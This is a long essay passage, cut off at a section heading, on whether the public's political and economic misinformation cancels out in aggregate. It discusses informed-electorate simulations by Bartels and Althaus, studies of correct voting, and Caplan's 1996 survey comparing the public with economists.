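Suppose 40 percent of voters would support a tariff if they understood its effects, and a common misunderstanding adds 20 points. Polls show 60 percent support every year. Then a recession raises informed support to 45 percent, and the polls show 65. A researcher would see stable opinion that responds to events by a reasonable amount, yet in every poll the majority supports a tariff that most voters would not support if they understood its effects.

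The same holds for the thermostat. If misinformation raises the desired level of spending by a fixed amount b, the polls measure

R = (D + b) − A

Because b stays the same from year to year, it drops out of the change in R. Wlezien's test uses yearly changes, so it would give the same result for any value of b. Van Hauwaert and colleagues used levels, but they gave each policy area its own constant, which would also absorb b. Similarly, a household thermostat that reads three degrees too low still switches the heating on and off promptly, but it keeps the house three degrees too warm.

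In the General Social Survey, measured confidence in the people running education moved by 18 points between 1974 and 1975. Smith attributes the shift to a change in how the survey arranged its questions. Every respondent in a given year faced the same arrangement, so its effect did not average out. If the survey had kept either arrangement throughout, the series would have looked steady, and researchers would have had no reason to suspect that the answers depended on the arrangement.

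The pull of random answers towards 50 percent can be just as steady from one poll to the next. The repeated polls establish only that noise in individual answers does not cause large swings in the total, which is still useful to know.

A slanted source creates a further problem because its bias may not be constant. Page and Shapiro observe that Americans tend to favour a military response when another country reportedly attacks American forces. In August 1964, Lyndon Johnson's administration reported two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, off Vietnam, and the second almost certainly never happened. A public that reacts sensibly to reports of an attack will react the same way to a false report, and the two reactions would look the same in the polls.

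Page and Shapiro knew this, and listed Tonkin as an example of official deception. They call a change in opinion rational if a citizen with typical American values would make it "when exposed to information from the U.S. media". By that standard, a misled public can still be rational. They blamed the main problem with American democracy on the elites who supply information, not on the public's ability to use it. This may be fair to the public, but it doesn't make decisions based on false information any better.

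The opinions of different groups also tend to move in parallel, which supports the same worry. Page and Shapiro's 1992 book showed that when richer Americans become more conservative, poorer ones usually do too, and later researchers found similar patterns by education and gender. The groups may be responding to real changes in the world, but groups that get their news from the same places would also move together if the news were wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

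In a footnote, Page and Shapiro define true preferences as those people would hold with full and accurate information. They call these preferences unknowable, because even the most diligent observer lacks full information, but they think one can reasonably infer that people's preferences differ from their true ones when they rely on false reports. Repeating a poll does not reveal the size of the difference if every round contains the same error. To estimate it, later researchers compared people who knew a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who knew little.

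## Estimates of how a fully informed electorate would choose

The simulation method starts with a survey that records how people voted, how much they know about politics, and background characteristics such as age, income and religion. Suppose that among retired union members, the least informed gave a candidate 40 percent of their votes and the best informed gave her 60 percent. A retired union member halfway up the knowledge scale would then have about a 50 percent chance of voting for her. A researcher estimates how this voter would choose if fully informed by setting their knowledge to the top of the scale, which raises the chance to 60 percent.

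No survey includes enough retired union members of every age, region and religion to compare them directly, so researchers fit an equation to the whole sample. The political scientist Larry Bartels used a version that amounts to

P = Φ(k × I + (1 − k) × U)

Here P is the probability that a person votes for a given candidate, and k is the person's knowledge, from 0 to 1. I is a score for how a fully informed person of the same background would lean, and U is the same score for a wholly uninformed person. The function Φ converts a score into a probability. The researcher estimates how much each background characteristic contributes to I and U by fitting the model to the reported votes. They then set k to 1 for everybody, which removes U, and average the resulting probabilities to get the candidate's simulated share of the vote.

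The simulation uses informed poor people to estimate what other poor people would choose. This avoids a weakness of Caplan's example, in which an informed 1 percent decides the election even if most of them are rich.

It also shows how far errors cancel. Suppose students are the only other voters and move in the opposite direction, from 70 percent support among the least informed to 50 percent among the best informed. If the two groups are the same size and everyone is halfway up the information scale, the candidate gets 50 percent from the union members and 60 percent from the students, or 55 percent overall. Full information would change every voter's probability of supporting her by 10 points, to 60 percent for union members and 50 percent for students, but her total would still be 55 percent. But if information moved the students towards her too, from 50 to 70 percent, full information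 would raise her total from 55 to 65 percent. Repeated polls would not reveal a constant bias of this kind.

### Six presidential elections

In *Uninformed Votes*, Bartels (1996) applied the method to the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He measured voters' knowledge using survey interviewers' ratings of each respondent, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been if the voter were fully informed. In *The Irrational Electorate*, an essay for general readers, Bartels describes the actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips.

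The gap in the national popular vote was smaller, averaging 3 points. It would have been about 10 points if every individual error had favoured the same candidate, and close to zero if the errors had cancelled. Aggregation therefore removed most of the error, but what remained could still decide a close election. Moving 3 percent of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 6 points, and many presidential elections have been closer than that. Bartels found strong evidence of a real gap in four of the six elections (1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992).

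The remaining errors helped incumbent presidents, who did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats, who did almost 2 points better. Bartels suggested that people who know little about politics are reluctant to support an unfamiliar challenger. Random votes cannot explain the incumbents' gain, because they pull results towards 50 percent and so should have narrowed the landslides that Richard Nixon won in 1972 and Ronald Reagan in 1984. But the size of each advantage is uncertain. Only five of the six elections had a sitting president on the ballot, and Jimmy Carter was the only Democrat among them, so it is hard to separate the effect of party from that of incumbency.

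Researchers later extended the method to include the decision whether to vote. In their simulations of presidential elections, more knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened people's existing preferences. Some people changed their vote, but these changes largely canceled out, so the 3-point gap is uncertain even for the United States.

### Opinions about policy

The estimated effects of ignorance are larger for survey questions about policy than for elections. One reason may be that voters can rely on party labels in an election, while policy questions often don't include them. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, simulated how fully informed respondents would answer more than forty policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He measured knowledge with factual questions instead of interviewers' ratings.

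In his 2003 book, Althaus put the average difference between surveyed and fully informed opinion at about 6.5 points. The differences often changed which answer had the most support, including on nearly half of the questions about governance. A fully informed public would have been more favourable to abortion rights, free markets and raising taxes to reduce the deficit, and less inclined to want more government.

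These shifts do not all favor one political side. This makes it less likely that the method just replaces the public's politics with a liberal or conservative elite's, although well-informed people could still share a mix of liberal and conservative views for reasons unrelated to what they know.

General political knowledge may be too crude a measure for questions about policy, since a person can name the chief justice without knowing whether crime is rising. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens therefore studied facts that bear directly on a policy. In one experiment, respondents who were told that the crime rate had been falling became less keen on spending money on prisons, and those who were told how small a part of the federal budget goes to foreign aid became less keen on cutting it. The facts had the most influence on people who already knew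 a lot about politics in general. The usual simulations treat such people as nearly fully informed, and so may miss mistakes that the best informed share with everyone else.

### Voting in line with one's own views

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk study whether people vote "correctly", meaning for the candidate who best matches their own values and priorities. In their original experiments, participants voted in a mock presidential primary and then received complete information about two of the candidates. About two-thirds said they would keep their vote.

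Researchers cannot repeat this procedure with a real electorate, so they use surveys. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, compare each voter's party loyalty, policy opinions and group attachments with what the candidates offered. They estimate the candidates' positions by averaging the perceptions of the more knowledgeable half of respondents, and they give more weight to the considerations that appear to matter most to the voter. They define the voter's correct choice as the candidate with the best overall match.

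Lau and Redlawsk found that about 70 percent of voters chose correctly in the elections Bartels had studied. For 1972 to 2004, Lau and colleagues put the average at 75 percent. It ranged from just under 51 percent in 1980, when the independent John Anderson was also a serious candidate, to just over 85 percent in 2004. Other things being equal, the most knowledgeable voters were about 20 points more likely to vote correctly than the least knowledgeable. A large policy difference between the candidates raised the chance of a correct vote by about 24 points compared with no difference, so some incorrect voting results from the similarity of the candidates' policies.

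These figures are rough. In the experiments, the survey-style calculation matched participants' fully informed judgment only about 74 percent of the time, so some of the votes it counts as mistakes were probably sound. The calculation also treats a voter's opinions as correct by definition, so someone who supports a tariff because of a misunderstanding and votes for the candidate who promises it counts as having voted correctly. For this reason, Bartels objects that the test is less demanding than his own.

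Even a perfectly measured rate of correct voting would not show who should have won. Suppose candidate A is the correct choice for 55 percent of voters and B for the other 45. If a quarter of each group votes for the wrong candidate, A's share falls to 52.5 percent and she still wins. If instead 30 percent of the voters who should choose A and 20 percent of those who should choose B vote for the wrong candidate, A gets 47.5 percent and loses, although the overall rate of correct voting falls only from 75 to 74.5 percent.

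### Miller's simulated referendums

Miller examined this problem with sixteen questions from the 1984 and 1988 election surveys, on subjects such as defence spending and aid to minorities. For each question, he treated people's stated opinions as votes in a referendum, then simulated an election in which everyone voted for the presidential candidate they believed was closer to them on that issue. If everyone had known the candidates' positions, the two votes would have given the same result.

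On average, barely 60 percent of voters correctly judged which candidate was closer to their view. Yet the same side won in the election and the referendum on twelve of the sixteen issues. The majority's share typically differed by 5.5 points between the two. Part of that difference was harmless, because random errors shrink a large majority without reversing it.

All four reversals involved majorities of less than 55 percent. Only seven issues were that close, so the simulated election was wrong on close questions about as often as a coin toss, though seven cases are very few. The reversals happened when the smaller side knew the candidates' positions better. On aid to minorities in 1984, for example, the majority's share fell from 54.3 percent in the referendum to 47.7 percent in the election. Majority supporters were more likely to be unsure where the candidates stood and so abstain, and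 those who did vote made more mistakes. The better-informed minority on this issue had lower incomes than the majority, so the richer side is not always better informed.

Miller reaches a more favorable view of the electorate than Bartels does, partly because he tests for only one type of error. Like Lau and Redlawsk, he takes people's opinions on the issues as their true preferences. He acknowledges that people might have held different opinions if they had been better informed, and that his data could not measure this.

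### Whether knowledge causes the difference

Bartels and Althaus compared informed people with uninformed people. They did not observe anyone becoming informed, so their results depend on the assumption that people of similar background would think alike if they knew the same things.

Suppose that some people are by temperament both curious about politics and tolerant of unconventional lives, and that their tolerance makes them support gay rights. In one group, 60 percent of the best informed members and 40 percent of the least informed might support gay rights, entirely because of this difference in temperament. The simulation would raise an averagely informed member's probability of support from 50 to 60 percent, even though a politics course for the whole group would change nobody's mind.

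Controlling for age, income and religion does not rule this out. Two Catholic nurses of the same age and income may disagree about how much equality matters, and this may affect both their votes and how closely they follow the news. In *Rethinking the Role of Political Information*, Matthew Levendusky (2011) tried to separate the effect of information from other differences between people, and found much smaller effects than earlier studies had.

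Adding people's values and party loyalties to the equation may not solve the problem, because information may change those too. If learning how poor families live makes someone care more about equality, a model that holds values fixed will miss part of information's effect. Bartels's approach may therefore overestimate the effect of knowledge, and a model with many more controls may underestimate it. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, but the surveys cannot show where.

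Errors in measuring political knowledge make these estimates more uncertain. An interviewer may mistake fluency for knowledge, and a short quiz may happen to cover the few things a person knows. In a thesis on political knowledge in democracies around the world, Weith found that technical features of the questions explain more than half of the variation in how reliably surveys measure knowledge. These differences in reliability can drastically change how much knowledge appears to matter. But Weith also found that the kind of model Bartels used can avoid this problem.

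In these studies, "fully informed" means as well informed as the people at the top of the knowledge scale. Even a perfect quiz would only identify the people who know most, and they can share false beliefs. Partisans who follow politics closely, for example, sometimes misjudge basic economic trends.

### Informing real people

Researchers can inform some people and observe how their answers change, which avoids comparing different people. The most ambitious attempts are deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers interview a random sample of citizens and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. Then they answer the same questions again.

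Participants' opinions often change, and not just at random. In Britain's first deliberative poll, on crime, in 1994, participants became less convinced that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime. This supports the simulations' main finding, that a better-informed public can hold different collective opinions from those of the public that pollsters normally interview. The effect of information is hard to isolate, though, because participants also spend a weekend talking to strangers and thinking harder than usual. They also all read the same briefing papers, so a slant in the papers would produce a shared error.

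Smaller experiments change fewer things at once. In *Civic Option*, Boudreau, Elmendorf and MacKenzie gave people either the candidates' party affiliations or a voter guide for local elections. Both helped people choose candidates who shared their policy views. Most people who could choose whether to receive information took it, including many with little interest in politics. Most of those who took it preferred the guide, even though the party labels were easier to use. So at least in local elections, some voters remain uninformed because useful information is hard to find, and giving it to them helps them choose better by their own standards.

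The newest work applies this approach to current elections and technology. *Does Informing Potential Voters Make for a More Informed Vote Choice*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, describes an experiment during New Jersey's 2025 election for governor. The researchers gave potential voters relevant information in several ways to test whether it raised turnout and the rate of correct voting. Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) built an AI chatbot to inform American voters and studied its effect on their political knowledge.

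Such experiments establish cause and effect better than the simulations do, but they test the effect of much less information. A voter guide tells people about a few candidates, whereas the simulations try to estimate the effect of everything a well-informed person has learned over many years. A small effect from a voter guide is therefore weak evidence that many years of following politics would also have a small effect.

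### How politicians would respond

Bartels's calculation for 1992 changes what voters know but keeps the candidates and their promises the same. If the electorate had been fully informed, the parties might have nominated other people, and the president might have governed differently over the previous four years.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, argue that it is impossible to judge how a democracy would perform from voters' behaviour alone. In their formal models, politicians anticipate how voters will react. Better-informed or more rational voters get better government in some of these models and worse government in others.

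It is less obvious how better information could harm voters. A mayor may work hard because voters cannot observe her ability directly and judge it by the state of the city. If voters knew her exact ability, they would learn nothing more about it from a well-run city, so she would have less reason to work hard. Voters would choose better between candidates, but the winner might do less work. Information about what she did in office could instead make her work harder, because voters could punish neglect more easily.

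This objection limits what the simulations can predict, but they can still test the miracle of aggregation, because it is reasonable to hold the candidates fixed for that purpose. The results cannot show that the country would have been better governed if its citizens had known more.

### Other countries, and a proposal to use the results

Simulated electorates elsewhere also sometimes choose differently from real ones. *Why information matters in politics*, a tutorial on the method, lists several examples. Full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In European Parliament elections, simulated support for some parties differed from actual support by more than 10 points. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij simulated an informed version of the 2016 Brexit referendum and found a majority for remaining in the EU.

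The Brexit result needs particular caution. Remain received about 48 percent of the vote, so a shift of just over 2 points would have reversed the outcome. Attitudes to immigration and national identity also strongly divided the two sides. If people with cosmopolitan values tend to know more about the EU than others of the same age and education, the simulation could count the effect of those values as an effect of knowledge.

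Ahlstrom-Vij nevertheless proposes using such models in government. Every adult could vote in his "modelled democracy", and a statistical model would then estimate what the public would have preferred if informed. He presents this as a way to deal with public ignorance without taking the vote away from anyone. Brennan had briefly discussed a similar idea under the name "government by simulated oracle".

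Uncertainties that are tolerable in research would then help decide who governs. Whoever designed the model would have to choose which facts count as political knowledge and whether to adjust for people's values, and in a close election either choice could change the winner. Citizens who disputed the result could not check it against the votes of a fully informed electorate, because none exists.

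## The 1996 survey comparing the public with economists

Caplan compared the public with professional economists rather than with the best-informed citizens, the standard used in simulated electorates. His data came from the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (SAEE), run in 1996 by The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. In July and August of that year, interviewers telephoned 1,510 randomly chosen American adults (1,511 by the sponsors' count) and 250 members of the American Economic Association. The economists all had PhDs in economics, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic economic policy. The margin of error was 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists.

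Caplan analysed the 37 questions that both groups answered. Eighteen of them each asked about one possible reason why the economy was not doing better, such as high taxes or too many immigrants. Respondents called it a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason, and Caplan scored these answers 2, 1 and 0. Most of the other questions also had three possible answers, such as good, bad or no difference. Two had two, and one had five, from "in a depression" to "growing rapidly".

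### Four biases

Caplan's Cato Unbound essay describes four biases in the public's answers. Anti-market bias is a tendency to underestimate how well markets turn the pursuit of profit into benefits for others. Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the gains from dealing with foreigners, and make-work bias is a tendency to underestimate the gains from producing the same goods with less labour. Pessimistic bias is a tendency to exaggerate economic problems and underrate the economy's past, present and future performance.

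| Bias | Question | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | What was more responsible for the recent rise in gasoline prices? | Supply and demand 22%, oil companies trying to increase profits 73% | Supply and demand 85%, oil companies 8% |
| Anti-foreign | Is the economy held back because companies are sending jobs overseas? | Major reason 68%, minor 25%, not a reason 6% | Major reason 6%, minor 35%, not a reason 58% |
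| Make-work | Was the recent downsizing of large corporations good or bad for the economy? | Good 21%, bad 59%, no difference 17% | Good 54%, bad 16%, no difference 27% |
| Pessimistic | Do most new jobs pay well? | Pay well 16%, low-paying 79% | Pay well 39%, low-paying 32%, neither 22% |

On gasoline, Caplan objects that if greed explains why prices rise, it is hard to explain why they ever fall. He argues for trade with a standard arithmetic example. Suppose an American worker can produce 6 cars or 6 tonnes of wheat a year, and a Mexican worker 1 car or 3 tonnes. If one American moves from wheat to cars and three Mexicans move from cars to wheat, total output rises by 3 cars and 3 tonnes, even though the American is better at both jobs. On downsizing, he points out that it took the work of nearly 95 Americans to feed 100 in 1800 and takes about 3 today, which freed the rest to make other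 things.

Some answers fit the four labels badly. The public was more likely than economists to blame excessive regulation (42 percent called it a major reason, against 23 percent) and to think tax cuts good for the economy (58 percent against 37). Neither view sounds hostile to markets. Opinion on trade also depended on the question. While 54 percent of the public said trade agreements had cost American jobs, 55 percent said they were good for the economy. These beliefs are compatible, and many economists seem to have held similar ones, since 89 percent called the agreements good but only 50 percent thought they had created jobs. Kiewiet and Mattozzi, who were critics of Caplan, later defended the public as supporters of free trade. Caplan replied that they put too much weight on a single survey question.

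The survey also asked the public some factual questions, whose answers can be checked without relying on economists' opinions. The average guess at the unemployment rate was 20.6 percent, when the true rate was about 5.5 percent. A few very high guesses can inflate an average, but more than half of those who gave a figure said 11 percent or more. The average guess at the profits of major corporations was 46.7 percent, and only 3 percent of the public answered correctly.

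### Gaps that random answers could produce

On each of the 37 questions, at most 3 percent of the public declined to give an opinion, though few people are likely to have thought much about topics such as the growth of business productivity. Some of the answers were probably non-attitudes of the kind Converse described, which can create a gap between two groups even if nobody is biased in any direction.

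In the survey, 97 percent of economists said the increased use of technology at work was good for the economy. Among the public, 70 percent said it was good, 17 percent said it was bad and 12 percent said it made no difference. Caplan attributes the public's reservations to make-work bias, but random answering by some of the public would produce nearly the same figures. If 44 percent had picked one of the three answers at random and everyone else had said "good", the result would have been about 71, 15 and 15 percent.

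Most of the other gaps are harder to explain this way. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 2 average 1. If the public were a mixture of people who agreed with economists and people who answered at random, its average would fall between the economists' average and 1. On about two-thirds of the three-answer questions, it falls outside that range. For "there are too many immigrants", the economists' average was 0.22 and the public's was 1.23. For jobs going overseas, the averages were 0.48 and 1.59. Random answers cannot move the average past 1, so many people must have leaned the same way.

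The public's answers may partly reflect a tendency to complain. The public rated 15 of the 18 listed problems as more serious than economists did, and it blamed both high taxes and tax breaks for business. Someone who agrees that almost anything is a major problem will appear anti-foreign on one question and anti-market on the next. But this tendency cannot explain the answers about gasoline, because that question asked people to choose between two causes.

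### The enlightened public

The economists differed from the public in more than their training. About 95 percent of them were men, and most lived in households with incomes of at least $75,000. Sixty-seven percent said their family's income had grown faster than the cost of living over the previous five years, compared with 14 percent of the public. The economists may have confused what was good for them with what was good for the country, or used economics to justify conservative politics.

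Caplan tested both suspicions by fitting a statistical model to each question. The model estimated how answers varied with age, race, sex, income, income growth, job security, party, ideology and being an economist. He then estimated how a person with the public's typical characteristics would answer if they were an economist and nothing else about them changed. He calls the result the enlightened public. The method is similar to Bartels's simulation of informed voters, but it uses a PhD in economics instead of a high score for political knowledge.

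The enlightened public would answer like the actual public if privilege and politics explained the whole gap between the public and economists, and like economists if they explained none of it. Caplan's essay attributes under 20 percent of the gap to self-serving bias. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan 2002), the journal article with the full test, reports that allowing for ideology and party slightly widened the gap, because the economists stood a little to the left of the public. Of the economists, 38 percent were Democrats and 20 percent Republicans, compared with 34 and 30 percent of the public.

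The economists' opinions also don't match either party's. *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan, 2001) compared moderate, independent economists with very conservative Republicans and very liberal Democrats. The economists worried less than the Republicans about high profits, executive pay and downsizing, and less than the Democrats about immigration, foreign aid and welfare.

General education accounts for more of the gap than privilege does. Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* gives estimates that also hold schooling constant. In these estimates, becoming an economist raises the share of typical people who attribute the rise in gasoline prices to supply and demand from 29 to 85 percent, and lowers the share who call jobs going overseas a major problem from 70 to 19 percent. Among the actual economists, 6 percent called it a major problem, so their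 other characteristics seem to explain part of the difference on that question. Those characteristics explain about half of the gap on high taxes, where the actual gap is 43 points and the estimated gap is 22. Across all 37 questions, the remaining gaps add up to about three-quarters of the original total.

These estimates rely partly on extrapolation. Every economist in the survey had reached the highest level of education, and very few were women or had modest incomes, so the survey included almost nobody with both a PhD in economics and the public's typical circumstances. The model therefore assumes that sex and income affect economists' beliefs as they affect everyone else's. Caplan's check on education is reassuring, because economists remained just as distinctive when he compared them only with other people who had postgraduate education.

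Like the simulated electorates, the estimates treat a difference between groups as the effect of knowledge. Some students may choose economics because they already think well of markets. If so, giving everybody an economics PhD would change public opinion less than the model predicts. Economists may also not be the right standard for judging the public's views.

### Rich and poor share the same beliefs

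Caplan also checked whether members of the public believe what suits them financially. With other characteristics equal, 44 percent of the poorest respondents and 42 percent of the richest called tax breaks for business a major problem. For excessive regulation, the figures were 33 and 31 percent. Income had little effect once he controlled for education.

This counts against the miracle of aggregation. If people's beliefs about the economy followed their own interests, rich and poor would tend to err in opposite directions, and some of their errors would cancel out. Caplan adds that selfish voters who misunderstood prices would not all want price controls, because some would expect to gain from high prices. Voters who share a mistaken belief and want what is best for the country have no such reason to disagree.

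### Education and economic training

More educated members of the public gave answers closer to the economists'. Education and economic training both had a detectable effect on answers to 21 of the 37 questions, moving them in the same direction on 19 and in opposite directions on 2. The two exceptions were about living standards over the next five years and in the next generation. On both, economists were more optimistic than otherwise similar people, while well-educated people were more pessimistic. Caplan counts too little optimism about the future as part of the public's pessimistic bias, so his evidence from education is weakest for that bias.

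To estimate how much education matters, he combined all 37 questions in one model:

answer = c + w × (0.093 × education + 0.157 × male + 0.122 × recent income growth + 0.099 × expected income growth + 0.059 × job security + economist)

"Economist" is 1 for economists and 0 for everyone else, so w is the effect of being an economist on the answer to a given question. The values of c and w vary from question to question, but the numbers in the bracket stay the same. Education has seven levels, from grade school to postgraduate study, and moving up one level has 9.3 percent of the effect of an economics PhD. Moving from the lowest level to the highest therefore has about 56 percent of that effect, or about 47 percent in a version that lets finishing college have a separate effect.

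The differences on single questions can be large. Among otherwise typical members of the public, 69 percent of the least educated called excessive immigration a major problem, compared with 26 percent of the most educated. Caplan thinks the most likely explanation is that educated people know more and think more clearly. But they may also have absorbed a common outlook at university, and the survey results fit both explanations.

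The other numbers in the bracket show that people with secure jobs and rising incomes also thought more like economists, though people with high incomes did not. A milder version of the objection that economists generalise from their own good fortune could therefore still hold. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon 1997), by the survey's designers, also reports that personal experience gave people a different picture of the economy from the one in official statistics.

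### Agreement about which problems matter more

The two groups partly agreed. Econlib's *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias* finds a correlation of 0.30 between the public's and economists' average scores for the 18 listed problems, so a problem that the public thought especially serious was somewhat more likely to rank high with economists. Both groups gave high scores to inadequate education and training (1.56 from the public and 1.61 from economists). When respondents picked the two most important economic problems from a list elsewhere in the survey, 38 percent of each group included the budget deficit. The gap between rich and poor worried economists more than the public (62 percent against 40 percent).

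For an elected government with a limited budget, agreement about priorities may matter more than agreement about how bad each problem is. If the public exaggerated every problem by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. But a correlation of 0.30 is far from a perfect ranking, and the public and economists disagreed sharply about some priorities. Slow productivity growth was among the two most important problems for 58 percent of economists and 9 percent of the public. The public gave foreign aid a score of 1.53, higher than most of the list, while economists gave it 0.14 and ranked it last.

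Across all 37 questions, the correlation is slightly negative. This figure means less than the first because a high score indicates pessimism on some questions and optimism on others. Reversing the scale of a few questions would therefore change the correlation without changing anybody's opinion.

### The limits of one American survey

Economists may adjust their answers to current conditions more than the public does. In a deep recession, economists might have been more worried about unemployment, and their answers closer to those of a public that always worries about it. Caplan replies that 1996 was an ordinary year, with inflation at 3 percent and unemployment between 5.4 and 5.7 percent. The timing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a single survey cannot show how much of it was permanent. Several questions also concerned passing events, such as that year's rise in gasoline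 prices.

The survey's designers wanted to learn how people judged the economy's record and prospects and what they blamed for its problems. They did not draw their questions at random from everything a government decides, so Caplan's finding that economists differ from the public on 31 of 37 questions does not mean that the public is wrong about five-sixths of economic policy. He suggests that later researchers might choose topics randomly from newspapers or economics journals.

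The survey covered all adults, including many who never vote, but this matters little because registered voters gave essentially the same answers as other people with similar characteristics. It is harder to infer votes from beliefs. Most of the questions asked how the economy works, and someone who blames oil companies for high prices may still oppose price controls. Caplan writes that the overall effect of mistaken beliefs on policy remains uncertain.

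### Newer surveys

Later studies show that the public and experts still disagree on average, but they have mostly asked different questions, so they do not show whether each of the four biases has grown or faded since 1996. *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2022) asked 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts how particular economic shocks would affect inflation and unemployment. Economists in the SAEE may have differed from the public partly because they knew the latest figures. The 2022 study avoided this problem by giving all respondents the same information about the shock and about past inflation and unemployment.

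Even so, the households' average beliefs differed greatly from the experts'. Individual answers also varied widely within both groups, and people disagreed even about whether a shock would push inflation or unemployment up or down. So households shared some of the differences from the experts, while others varied from person to person. The experts' disagreement contrasts with 1996, when 80 percent of economists said that immigration was not holding the economy back at all. Still, in an earlier version of the study, Andre and colleagues found that the experts' predictions came close to those of standard economic models.

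People seem to disagree partly because they think of different mechanisms. Someone who hears that interest rates will rise may expect prices to go up because businesses will pass on their higher borrowing costs, while someone else may expect inflation to fall because households will spend less. If most of the public thinks of the first mechanism and most experts think of the second, the public's average answer will differ from the experts' even if the public isn't hostile to markets or foreigners.

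*How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions*, a comparison on the British website Economics Observatory, covers policy statements, such as the claim that a ban on advertising junk food would reduce child obesity. It records separately whether people have an opinion and whether those who have one agree with the statement, which helps to distinguish ignorance from bias. In the SAEE, where almost everyone gave an answer, a person with no view and a person who believed that a problem was minor could both score 1.

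Evidence from Europe suggests that disagreement about immigration is partly about values. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy on attitudes* (2020) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which people who put a high value on tradition and security saw a greater threat in immigration than people who put a high value on tolerance and the welfare of everyone. The 2020 study itself investigated whether economic knowledge makes people with opposed worldviews disagree more about immigration. If it does, Caplan's estimate for this issue needs correction, because his model assumes that economic training pushes everybody in the same direction. Training might instead make some people more favourable to immigration and others less, and the average effect would then depend on how many of each a country has.

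## Whether expert consensus can define public bias

On the SAEE's scale from 0 to 2, the public scored jobs going overseas at 1.59 as an economic problem, and economists scored it at 0.48. If the economists were right, the whole gap of 1.11 was the public's error. If the right score was 1, the public erred by 0.59 in one direction and the economists by 0.52 in the other, and the survey results would look exactly the same. In general,

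gap = public's average error − economists' average error

so the survey measures the difference between the two errors and neither error alone. The subtraction also assumes that both groups answered the same question. Part of the gap is not error at all if "major reason" meant different things to them, or if some people expressed what they wanted instead of what they thought was true.

### The case for deferring to economists

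In his essay for Cato Unbound, Caplan relies on people who are unusually likely to know the answer when a question can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as how immigration affects the economy overall. He presumes that economists are right when they agree, unless evidence shows otherwise. Anyone who suspects economists of a particular bias can test for it, as he did with income and ideology. If the test finds no such bias, the burden of proof falls on whoever disagrees with them. In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) compares economists to doctors, who have a goal that nearly everyone shares and specialised knowledge of how to reach it.

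The argument depends on economists agreeing with each other, and they agree more than their reputation suggests. Steelman (2016), in *Why Do Economists and the Public Disagree?*, cites an analysis that found broad consensus on many issues in more than a year of answers from a University of Chicago panel of leading economists. Surveys of American economists in 2005 and 2007 also found considerable agreement.

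Caplan mostly relies on simple conclusions. For example, economists expect a cap on petrol prices well below the market price to cause shortages and queues, and they can advise against it without knowing how long the queues will be. The political scientist Paul Quirk said Caplan had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of expert opinion. Caplan accepted the description and thought it helped his case, because the public rejects even the easy conclusions.

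The economist Donald Wittman accepted that economists and the public disagree but doubted that the gap was big enough to matter. Caplan replied that the two groups differ by 0.52 on average across the SAEE's questions. Among the public, very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans differ by only 0.30. This answers Wittman well, but the size of the gap doesn't show which side is wrong.

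The economists Daniel Klein and Tyler Cowen objected that Caplan judges the public against the views of the typical economist, though his own views are far from them. *How Much Defer To Experts?*, a blog post by his colleague Robin Hanson, quotes Caplan's reply that expert competence is "where I start, not necessarily where I finish". Caplan attributes his disagreements partly to his libertarian values and partly to an anti-market bias that other economists have not fully overcome. This position is consistent, but it requires him to accept that economists can share a systematic error and that values can divide well-informed people. A post on Econlib asks why the public's disagreement with economists should be called bias when Caplan's isn't. Hanson asks how much disagreement with experts suggests irrationality, and Caplan's method does not set a threshold.

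### Errors that economists may share

A model can control for income and party because many rich people and many Democrats are not economists, so it can estimate how those traits affect beliefs in the rest of the population. It cannot control for economic training in the same way, because that training is what distinguishes economists from everyone else. If every textbook contained the same mistake, Caplan's model would count belief in that mistake as part of the effect of knowing economics.

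Jeffrey Friedman, editor of *Critical Review*, argued in his exchange with Caplan that a doctorate certifies that someone has absorbed what a faculty believes, and that Caplan would hardly defer to economists trained in the Soviet Union. The philosopher Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore added that economists often follow each other. If they do, the 250 economists in the SAEE provide much less evidence than 250 people who reached their conclusions independently.

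Caplan replies that readers should open a basic economics textbook, then read the survey questions and judge for themselves. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the arguments behind the consensus instead of the consensus itself, and readers who can judge those arguments have little need for a poll of economists.

Economists have more in common than their training. The philosopher David Estlund worried that some trait that goes with higher education may be distorting judgment, and that nobody has yet thought to control for it. Researchers now know to control for race and sex, but in the 1930s many people would not have seen the need. Caplan pointed to his statistical controls and added that educated people have long been more tolerant than others. But Estlund had already granted him the controls, and no control can rule out a trait that nobody has identified.

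Experiments can detect some shared leanings that controls miss. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each statement. The economists agreed less when a statement was attributed to someone outside the mainstream or to no one. Some of the profession's agreement therefore seems to come from deference to its own authorities. The statements may still be true, and names may sway the public just as easily.

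### When the consensus moves

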